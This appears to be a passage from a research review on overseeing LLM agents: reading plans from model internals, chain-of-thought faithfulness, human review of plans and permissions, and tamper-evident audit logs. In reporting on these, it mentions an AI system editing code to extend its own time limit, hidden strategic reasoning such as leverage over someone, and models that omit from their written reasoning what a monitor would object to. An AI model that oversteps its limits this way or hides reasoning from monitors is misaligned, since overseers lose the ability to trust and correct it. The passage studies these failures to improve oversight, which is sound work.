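A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyme is a convenient test of whether it looks further ahead, because the end of a line limits what can come before it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme words in advance. Anthropic gives the example of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". Its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word with little forethought.

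A control is also needed here, because the next few words of any text are partly predictable. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes to predict the rhyme word from the model's activity at the line break, and trains the same kind of probe on ordinary prose for comparison. If the probes could predict words equally far ahead in prose, their success with rhymes would be weak evidence of planning.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read plans without training a probe for each one. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations would change what the model goes on to say. For layer *ℓ*, they average this effect over a thousand prompts and all later positions in the text:

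*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>

Applying *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> to the current activations and then running the model's output step gives a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the activity for "fight" with that for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", which is good evidence that the model was using the planned rhyme.

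They also tried 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, the model has to identify a spider before it can say how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from eight to six. Such swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens therefore finds steps that the model often relies on.

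The lens works on single tokens, but a plan also includes the order and details of its steps. During the migration, the lens might list "backup", "verify" and "switch", but the manager would still not know whether the agent meant to verify before or after the switch, or how many tables it would check.

### LLM agents and their plans

An agent's next action is easier to read than its later ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes the planned actions of a language model navigating to a goal. The best probe identified the next action with 66% accuracy, but the best results for sequences of five and seven actions were 7.3% and 3.8%. Compounding errors explain only part of the drop, because five independent predictions at 66% accuracy would all be correct about 13% of the time.

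The researchers tried probes with one, two and four layers to check that the probes weren't solving the navigation problem themselves. If they had been, the largest probe should have done best, but it didn't do so consistently.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for an internal sign that an agent is losing track of its plan. Early in each of 80 simulated household chores, they asked Llama-3.1-70B for a plan, and then recorded its activations before each action. Afterwards they replayed the same actions and observations with the request and the plan removed from the history. The difference between the two sets of activations is

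contrast = 1 − cos(*h*<sub>with</sub>, *h*<sub>without</sub>),

which is zero when they point in the same direction. The contrast averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a smaller model of the same family it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta explain that their experiment can't show that agents forget their plans after one step, because removing the plan also shortens the history and moves everything after it. To separate these effects from the plan's content, researchers would have to replace the plan with filler of the same length, a shuffled version or a paraphrase. The agent's later thoughts also repeat parts of the plan, so replaying them puts some of its content back into the history that is supposed to lack it. In another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time to about 0.13.

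In 74% of the 31 runs that a judging model labelled as departing from the agent's plan, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the first departure. But the contrast usually fell in this model anyway, so an alarm set at that level would probably also go off in runs that kept to the plan. Mehta and Datta describe the result as retrospective and don't offer it as a warning system.

They also tested what happens when a program deletes old messages to save space, as it might during a long migration:

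| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The full history | 57% |
| Its instructions and the last four messages | 22% |
| The same, plus the plan | 21% |
| The same, plus reminders triggered by a probe | 25% |

Each row covers 150 runs, but the surviving records don't allow a proper estimate of uncertainty. Even so, it is clear that keeping the plan didn't make up for losing the rest of the history. In a separate test, repeatedly putting the plan back into the text made no difference, although reminders had helped the programming agents that Liu and colleagues studied. An agent probably also needs a record of what it has done and seen. For example, a migration agent can make little use of Friday's plan if it no longer has the result of the failed count.

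### The reasoning that a model writes down

The other way to look inside an LLM agent is to read its chain of thought. This is written in plain words, so a supervisor needs neither a probe nor access to the network, and it often appears before the agent acts. However, it may not describe what actually produces the action.

A model's written reasoning is likely to contain real information about its plan. The model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes the next token. Once it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and saw 21, 42 and 49 appear at successively later layers, all before the model had written anything. Those three steps fitted into one pass, but a schedule for copying forty tables probably wouldn't. If the model has to write down part of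 the schedule to work it out, the text is part of the planning process.

In the navigation study, the one-layer probe's accuracy in decoding the next action rose from 46% to 51% once the model had written its reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning helped determine that action, although sequences of five or more actions were easiest to decode before the reasoning was written.

Gurnee and colleagues found a further connection between what a model reports and how it reasons. They split the activity representing a concept into the part their lens can read and the remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. But when they replaced only that part with another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the remainder. The readable part also accounted for most of the effect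 on unspoken reasoning steps. If reports and deliberate reasoning draw on the same small store of information, a model's account of its reasoning has some chance of being accurate.

The same experiments also show that that account can leave things out. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", neither of which appeared in the text. In safety evaluations, the lens picked up strategic considerations, such as leverage over someone, that didn't appear explicitly in the model's output. A model might also learn to omit from its written reasoning whatever a monitor would object to.

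A model can also give an account that doesn't match what it is doing. The researchers showed a model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal activity for "Spanish" with that for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote fluent Spanish. This shows that a model can carry out a routine task without relying on the information it uses to report on that task. It doesn't show how often such mismatches occur on their own, because the researchers caused this one on purpose.

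The agent that chose Sunday because of a sample schedule could be an example of this. If the choice was routine, the schedule may never have entered the part of the activity that the model can report, so the model could give a false reason without hiding anything.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes Tele-Lens, a method that looks for the final answer in a model's internal activity at every token of its reasoning, to find how early it appears. If researchers can read the answer from the activity at the first few words, the rest of the reasoning may only justify it. Or the model may be checking a first guess that it would have abandoned if the check had failed. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the reasoning partway through and see whether the answer changes.

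A supervisor should therefore give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it leaves out. If the agent writes "only three tables checked, but time is short", she has good reason to stop it, but if it doesn't mention skipping tables, she still needs to check the log to see whether it did.

### Weights and triggers are harder to find

Researchers know much less about how networks represent trade-offs than about how they represent future steps. In the Sokoban work, each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 points, and the agent preferred shorter routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to train a probe to read each plan's value from the network, but failed. Their 2025 study suggests a reason. The network extends possible routes from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and usually chooses the first route that connects. Shorter routes connect sooner, so the network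 can choose them without comparing lengths.

This is a problem for a display of weights. The agent trades one thing for another quite reliably, but there is no figure for downtime or distance to show the supervisor. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels resemble a measure of value in some respects, since they carry positive signals from targets and negative ones from obstacles, but these signals don't include the penalty for each step.

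The chess network's preference for safe play is probably the clearest internal trade-off in these studies. The researchers located it, and when they weakened it, the moves changed. They had to choose which chess concepts to look for, such as threats and king safety. For a database migration, somebody would first have to choose which considerations to look for, and the lens would show only that "downtime" or "cost" was active, not how much each one counted. Researchers could estimate a weight by strengthening the activity for "downtime" in small steps until the agent changed its copying method. However, the manager can already test the same choice much more simply by stating different prices in the instructions.

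What makes a model change its plan is slightly better understood, at least in Sokoban. When a route runs into an obstacle, the network puts a negative number there, and the mechanism that extends routes carries it back along the path. This removes the bad section and lets another route form. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent dropping a route that turns out to be blocked, and planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. A supervisor could notice this replanning from outside the model, as an unexplained delay.

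But a Sokoban player can see the whole board, and an obstacle is a single square. The migration agent has thousands of lines of results, any of which might have made it change course. In the closest experiment with a language model, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that its last choice between A and B had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice. The prompt named the outcome and both options, so the model didn't have to find the trigger among other events. The experiment also identified the decision to change, while a supervisor usually needs to know the cause.

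Rerunning the job on a test copy may again be an easier way to check why the agent changed its plan. If the agent still changes its plan with no records missing, the 212 missing records weren't the reason, or at least not the only one.

### Early enough to act

None of these researchers showed a supervisor a display of internal activity, so whether she could use one in time is still untested. The Sokoban results are encouraging about timing, since 50 steps of warning would be plenty. For language models, the method in the navigation study gave one step of warning with moderate accuracy. One step is enough to stop a mistaken switch, but by then the agent has usually written the command, and a program can hold the command without access to the network's internal activity.

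False alarms would be a second difficulty. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the runs in which the agent is going to skip verification, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the agent skips it in 20 of every 1,000 runs, the probe raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and the manager might reasonably start to ignore them.

A supervisor may not be able to use probes and lenses at all, because they need the model's activations, and a company that uses a model over the internet normally receives only text. The model's developer, or a company running an open model on its own machines, could apply them for her. They would have to repeat much of the work for each new model, because a probe trained on one network's activations doesn't work on another's.

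These obstacles matter less before a system goes into use. Testers can run the same migration hundreds of times, wait hours for an analysis and discard the false alarms. If they found that the agent's activity pointed to an early switch whenever the job was running late, the company could lock the switch command before the first real weekend. The manager then wouldn't need to watch the network.

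## Do people supervise LLM agents better when they can see the plan?

A database manager usually has to supervise an LLM agent using a plain-English plan before the work and a trace afterward, and few managers will ever see the output of a probe. In the experiments with vehicle operators, showing reasons on the screen usually helped people accept good advice but often did little to help them reject bad advice. An LLM agent's plan might help supervisors more than those reasons did, because anyone can read it, or less, because a language model can make almost any plan sound sensible.

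In the main experiments with LLM agents, every participant saw a plan or a trace, and the researchers varied its form or what participants could do with it, so the results can't show what a supervisor would lose without seeing a plan.

### Trusting a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who each did six simulated everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

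Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The answers from the 63 people who could not change anything are the clearest evidence, because the agent carried out exactly the plans they had judged.

| Job | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs with the right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
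| Credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the share of correct outcomes ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan failed because it put two transactions into one step, and the program carried out only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but nearly nine in ten people still trusted the plan. A migration plan with a step called "copy and verify the tables" could fail the same way.

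The plan for Japan had no such flaw, but the agent often went on to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful review of the plan would not have prevented that error.

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans can mislead people, and the results for the currency job support this well. The credit card results are less clear, because the researchers counted trust in that plan as a mistake based on its rating below 5, although the plan worked in 78% of runs. Across all groups, participants' trust matched the plan's rating half the time, as it would for someone who trusted all six plans. The three flawed plans were also for the three jobs that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of the job.

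Letting people edit the plan didn't make their trust more accurate. It raised the share of correct currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%, but on average it made all three sound plans worse. The alarm job succeeded in 89–95% of runs when people left its plan alone and in 75–82% when they could edit it. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some may have removed details that looked redundant but that the agent needed. Editing also increased the frustration, mental effort and time pressure that participants reported.

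GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and a current agent would probably manage most of these jobs. Participants were also handling someone else's invented bank account for a bonus of five pence per good result, whereas the manager knows her own database and has more to lose. The experiment is better evidence about people than about agents. After a short tutorial, most participants did not distinguish a plan that would work from one that only read well.

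### Checking finished work

Many people only check an agent's result instead of watching it work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the research system with an editable plan, which also keeps a trace of what an agent does on the web.

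In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once with the existing display. One job was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the display at that moment.

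A plan would have been little help here. "Find the ticket prices" is a sensible step, and the agent did produce prices, but it made wrong assumptions along the way that a person could find only by reading a long, repetitive trace.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A checklist showed which requirements the answer met and then listed the agent's assumptions, such as where the family lived. Participants judged whether each answer was right.

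| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 427 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 294 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 542 seconds |

The checklist did best, but only by six judgements over the flowchart. Each format had its own questions, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The checklist also took longest. It left out so much of the process that people went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart.

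Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." People seem to check whether they would have taken the same approach, but an agent can take a good approach and still misread a price. The flowchart shows the approach and little else, which would explain why it did worst.

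In the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement or assumption showed the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New interface | Effect size (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
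| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, corrected for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. All three effects are uncertain because so few people took part. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and time include zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The time saving applies only to cases where people identified the error.

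The published averages imply that participants in this sample caught no more errors with the new interface than with the old display, identifying 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The whole rise in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the old display. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface than with the old display.

The ticks on the checklist may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The study didn't test ticks based on an independent check.

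Participants could also search the web and redo a job themselves, and several did. This may have hidden a real difference between the displays. A study of twelve people who work with technology and already use agents can show designers how a checklist goes wrong, but it can't establish that a better one would also fail.

### Taking part while the agent works

A person who takes part while the agent is working can correct an error before later steps depend on it. In the experiment with the everyday assistant, 124 people could approve, correct or replace each action, and 114 of them changed at least one. This clearly helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent's mistake was a single visible choice that a person could compare with the request. The share of correct outcomes there rose from about 5% to about 23%. On the other five jobs, taking part made no reliable difference. Over all six,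 the agent working alone succeeded in 54% of runs, and people who could change both the plan and the actions succeeded in 56%.

Spreadsheets seem to suit this kind of supervision better. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues describe Pista, an agent that pauses after each step. The user first edits a list of requirements. Pista then shows where each step belongs in the plan, highlights the cells it affects, and gives the formula and a reason for it. The user can ask a question or change the step. A change starts a new branch of the plan and keeps the old one, so the user can go back to it.

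Sabouri and colleagues had sixteen people use both Pista and an ordinary spreadsheet agent. They report that, with Pista, participants found errors that a review of the finished sheet would have missed, and felt that the result was partly their own work. The researchers conclude that meaningful oversight depends on taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work cannot replace this.

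That is a strong conclusion to draw from sixteen people and one kind of task. A spreadsheet step is small and produces a formula its owner can read, whereas copying a database table produces thousands of rows that nobody will read. A sense of ownership also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since people may be less critical of work they regard as their own. The larger experiment found a benefit on only one job in six, though it used a much older model and didn't have Pista's explanations beside each step. Taking part probably helps when the person can judge a step from what is on the screen and knows something the agent doesn't.

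Checking each step also takes time. At thirty seconds a step, a manager would spend over an hour on the migration's 127 steps, spread across a whole night. Pu and colleagues found that their panel of unstated decisions added mental load, partly because its suggestions were too frequent or looked too many steps ahead. One person they interviewed kept missing the end of a run despite watching for it. Another, who had no technical background, couldn't follow the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it."

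### What users of Claude Code refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to carry out a single action. These figures come from daily use of the product, where no researcher has asked people to look for errors.

A low rejection rate could mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests.

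The sample is too large for chance to explain such a low rate, but how well the rate applies to developers at work is less clear. Having none of their own files at stake may have made the testers careless, while knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The decline over a session fits the idea that people stop reading requests once they have seen enough of them, but some of it may occur because testers who click through quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner.

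Whether an agent should wait for a person depends partly on how often that person catches dangerous mistakes. If the manager in the earlier example caught only 13.6% of them, waiting half an hour for her approval would not be worthwhile.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual actions. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's February study had found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

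Anthropic had a product to defend in the August article, where it explained why it would replace most permission requests with an automated check of each action. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the automated check would let 11% through. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to systems in use, which would include moving a company's only customer database.

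### Whether plans are a better place for review

Perhaps companies should ask people to review plans, but the two rejection rates, 39% and 3%, are weak evidence for this. They don't establish that people read plans but approve actions without checking them.

The two rates count different things. A plan covers a whole job, while a permission request covers one action among many. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each request, independently of the others, the chance of at least one rejection in a job with 17 requests is

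1 − 0.97¹⁷ ≈ 40%.

Users might therefore reject something in as many jobs through permission requests as through plans. Rejections probably cluster in the same jobs, which would lower the share of jobs with a rejected request, but the gap between plans and actions is still much smaller per job than the raw rates suggest.

Nor is a rejection the same as a caught error. If *f* is the share of plans with a serious flaw, then

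rejection rate = *f* × (share of flawed plans rejected) + (1 − *f*) × (share of sound plans rejected).

Suppose one plan in five is flawed. Two very different supervisors would both produce Anthropic's figure:

| Supervisor | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | All plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads closely and has firm preferences | 95% | 25% | 39% |
| Rejects plans without regard to their flaws | 39% | 39% | 39% |

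People have many reasons to reject a sound plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A language model classified the decisions, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, plans mostly contain the decisions that users want to make themselves. A user may reject a sound plan because she wants a smaller change, or because reading the plan gave her a better idea.

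Such rejections are useful. A manager who rejects the offline copy because she would rather pay to keep the shop open is supervising a trade-off, which she could do because she saw the plan. But her rejection doesn't show that she would have noticed a missing verification step. Some of the 39% may also come from people who asked for a plan because they meant to read it, whereas permission requests interrupt everyone who hasn't turned them off.

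A direct test would be to put a serious flaw into some plans and count how many people catch it, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command in some permission requests. The experiment with the everyday assistant is the closest to this. Among the participants who could not change anything, between 10% and 21% withheld their trust from each flawed plan. In Anthropic's test, a similarly low 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. The participants, tasks and questions were too different for a close comparison, but these figures give no evidence that people find flaws more easily in plans than in commands.

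A better argument for reviewing plans, which doesn't depend on rejection rates, is that a plan arrives once, before the supervisor is tired of being asked. Only the plan can reveal that a step is missing. If the agent never intends to verify the copy, no permission request for verification will appear, and the manager would have to notice its absence among a hundred other requests. But a permission request can reveal details the plan leaves out, for example that the command for "verify" reads only three tables. The two flawed currency transactions were visible in the plan, while the wrong itinerary for Japan appeared only when the agent chose it, so reviewing plans and reviewing permission requests can't replace each other.

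### Approving, taking part and stepping in

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that an approval request or a pause button can give only the appearance of oversight. They write that to step in effectively, a person needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to act in time. They also describe a "goal-plan-execution gap": an agent can misread the goal when it writes the plan, and can depart from the plan when it acts. A person who approves the plan has therefore checked only the step from goal to plan.

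Passi and Singh's example of the second half is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A plan with the step "run the experiments" would have given no warning of this. They add that a supervisor who has no way to prevent such failures may still take the blame for them.

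Passi and Singh base their argument on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers set agents repeatable tasks and study the results afterwards. Such fieldwork can show how an acceptable result can conceal a shortcut, but not how often this happens. Anthropic's test also raises a difficulty for their list of conditions. The testers could see a clearly dangerous command and had a button to refuse it, yet 86% let it through. They seem to have lacked attention more than information or control. Passi and Singh partly allow for this when they ask companies to give supervisors enough time, training and authority, but a company could meet all those conditions and still wear its supervisors out with requests.

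Expertise seems to help. In the June analysis, users whom the model rated as experts on the task reached a verified success in 15% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4% for novices. But the model rated people partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so some of the difference comes from how Anthropic measured expertise.

Anthropic argued in a February study that a supervisor doesn't have to approve every action, as long as she is "in a position to intervene when it matters". As evidence, it reported that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users. The higher rate suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention.

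The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% it had already helped enough. Claude classified these reasons, and the analysis covers only problems that someone noticed, so it would leave out a dangerous command that the user missed. People who approve each action in advance also have less need to interrupt, so part of the rise in interruptions may only reflect a change in working habits.

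An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
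| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Over a third of these stops concern trade-offs, where the manager's judgement is most useful. Such questions mean she doesn't have to watch the agent work, but the agent has to recognise when it needs to ask. The agent that couldn't find the price of a child's ticket estimated it and carried on without asking. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

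A company can combine these approaches within one job. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its ability. They could also set it separately for each action. In February, only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a job of 127 steps would contain about one irreversible action, which in the migration would be the switch to the new server.

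The manager could therefore choose the copying method on Friday, when she can still weigh downtime against cost. She could then leave the copying to the agent, which would send her only one request that night, for the switch.

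## How can the record of a plan be audited?

Some months after the migration, a customer asks about an order from that weekend, and the company can't find it. An auditor who had no part in the migration has to work out whether the agent lost the order. The auditor asks what the agent planned, who approved which version, what changed and why, and whether the agent's actions match the last approved version.

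The agent's trace contains some of the answers to these questions, but it was not designed to provide them. Plans in a trace rarely have version numbers, and the manager's approval may be recorded in a different program.

### One entry in full

The record needs a separate entry for each version of the plan. Suppose that on Saturday night the agent proposed copying the orders table again, and the manager approved this from home at 1:50. The entry could look like this:

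| Field | Entry 57 | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Plan version | 2, replacing version 1, which the manager approved on Friday | Logging program |
| Subgoal affected | Copy verified | Agent |
| Trigger | The count of the orders table failed at 1:40 | Checking program |
| Evidence | 48,310 orders on the old server, 48,098 on the new one. The other 39 tables match. The shop was closed to orders during the count | Both servers |
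| Stated reason | The last transfer stopped early, so copying the table again should fill the gap | Agent |
| Options rejected | Copy all forty tables again (hours more downtime). Postpone the move (misses Monday's deadline). Switch anyway (loses 212 orders) | Agent |
| Approval | Database manager, 1:50, version 2 only: copy the orders table, count it on both servers, compare. Shop to reopen by 3:00. No switch until she has seen the new count | Approval program |
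| Resulting actions | Table copied by 2:03. 48,310 orders on each server at 2:06 | Command logs of both servers |
| Link | Fingerprint of entry 56 | Logging program |

The last column shows the auditor how far to trust each line. The servers and the approval program would have recorded their lines even if the agent had written nothing. The stated reason and the rejected options came only from the agent, and those two lines contain the whole trade-off and most of the explanation for the change.

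A program outside the agent should record the proposal, the approval and the result as each happens. If the agent writes the whole entry afterwards, it can fit its stated reason to the outcome. The record should also include the full text of the plan before and after the change. To let someone rerun the job later, it should include the model's version, its instructions and everything the agent had read when it proposed the change.

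### Linking the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a hash-linked log, the fingerprint of each entry covers both the entry *e* and the fingerprint before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*e*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

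The sign ‖ means that the program joins the two before it computes the fingerprint. Suppose someone later changes 48,098 in entry 57 to 48,310 to hide a failed count. The fingerprint of the altered entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. If the forger corrects entry 58, entry 59 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A forger who can write to the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, probably in less than a second. The company therefore has to send the newest fingerprint somewhere the forger can't reach, for example by emailing it to an outside accountant every hour. After that, changing any earlier entry produces a fingerprint that differs from the accountant's copy.

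The method can't protect entries added after the last email. Someone could delete the final forty minutes of the log, and the remaining chain would have no broken links. The method also can't show that an entry was never written or was false from the start.

### Tying an approval to an action

If the manager clicks "Approve" in a chat window at 1:50, the log may show only that she approved something. An approval is much more useful to an auditor if it includes the fingerprint of the exact plan version and a list of the actions it allows.

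Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, define such a decision by its version number, the actions it authorises (*A*), the effects it forbids (*D*) and the conditions under which it holds (*C*). At 1:50, *A* contains the copying, counting and comparing, *D* contains the switch, and *C* is that the shop reopens by 3:00. The work still owed is

pending = *A*<sub>latest</sub> \ done,

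where "done" contains only actions whose effects the auditor can see in the business's own data. The auditor then checks that nothing in *D* happened, and that everything in *A* did, as long as it was still possible and its conditions still held. An agent that stops after every approval would pass the first check and fail the second.

Deng and colleagues looked for the points at which a decision loses its effect:

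| What they tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Three language models, with 300 approvals and 300 refusals | 7 approved jobs unfinished, no forbidden action carried out |
| CrewAI, a program for running agents, resuming jobs after a pause | 336 of 672 approved actions never ran |
| Agno, another such program, when a payment had used up a reserve that the approval required | All four transfers went ahead with each model |
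| 59 published workflows that ask a person to approve a step | 4 carried out the step after "Reject" |

Most of these faults were in the software around the model. The researchers chose cases likely to expose problems, so the figures don't show how often approvals fail in ordinary use. One of the four faulty workflows followed its path for rejections but then recorded the status as "Approved", so an auditor who relied on that record would find an approval that nobody gave. All four contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only that the step existed would have passed them.

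Tying an approval to an action doesn't show that the person understood the action. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers let a clearly dangerous command through, and each of those approvals would have matched its command. The check also depends on an honest description of the action. If the manager approves a command called "verify" that reads three tables, her approval matches the action even though the name doesn't tell her about the tables.

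### Records that the agent doesn't keep

The auditor can compare entry 57 with records from other systems. The new server's log should show a count of the orders table at 2:06. The cloud provider's bill should include the extra capacity for the live copy. The payment company's list of payments should match the shop's list of orders.

For the missing order, the payment company's records are the most useful, because neither the agent nor the shop wrote them. Suppose they show a payment at 1:12 on Sunday morning, and neither server has an order for it. The order counts on the two servers would still have matched at 2:06, so the agent could have counted accurately without detecting the missing order.

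Unlike the compliance score, this comparison can include quantities, since the server's log would show whether the agent verified three tables or all forty.

An outside system records only what reaches it, so the payment company has no record of the agent reading a file on its own machine. Clocks on different systems can disagree by a few seconds, which is enough to make it unclear whether a count came before or after the last order. An agent with an administrator's password may also be able to edit the server's log, so the best records for an audit are in systems the agent can't change.

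### Sampling and replaying

A company that runs agents all year will have far more entries than anyone can read, so an auditor has to sample. If a fraction *f* of the entries in a large log is faulty, a random sample of *n* entries contains at least one faulty entry with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A random sample of 300 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty entry if one in a hundred is faulty, but only a 26% chance if one in a thousand is. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults, but it is likely to miss a single change of plan that destroyed a database. An auditor should check every action that is hard to undo and sample the rest.

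To help find out why the system changed its plan, testers can rerun the job from 1:40 with and without the supposed trigger, as in the earlier tests on a copy of the database. They need the same model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

Replaying a run shows how the agent tends to behave, but it doesn't establish what the agent did in the original run. Suppose the agent makes a bad decision in 5% of runs. The chance that it makes that decision in none of twenty replays is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the auditor might then wrongly conclude that the original record was false.

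An entry can pass all of these checks and still give an untrue reason. For example, the agent may have recopied the orders table because its training gave it a habit of retrying whatever failed last, and written the comparison with three other options afterwards. The fingerprints would prove that it gave this reason at 1:44 and that nobody changed it later, which stops both the agent and the company from inventing a better reason once they know the outcome. But the recorded reason may still be false, just as a written chain of thought may be unfaithful, so the field in entry 57 is called "stated reason".

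### From flight recorders to the ethical black box

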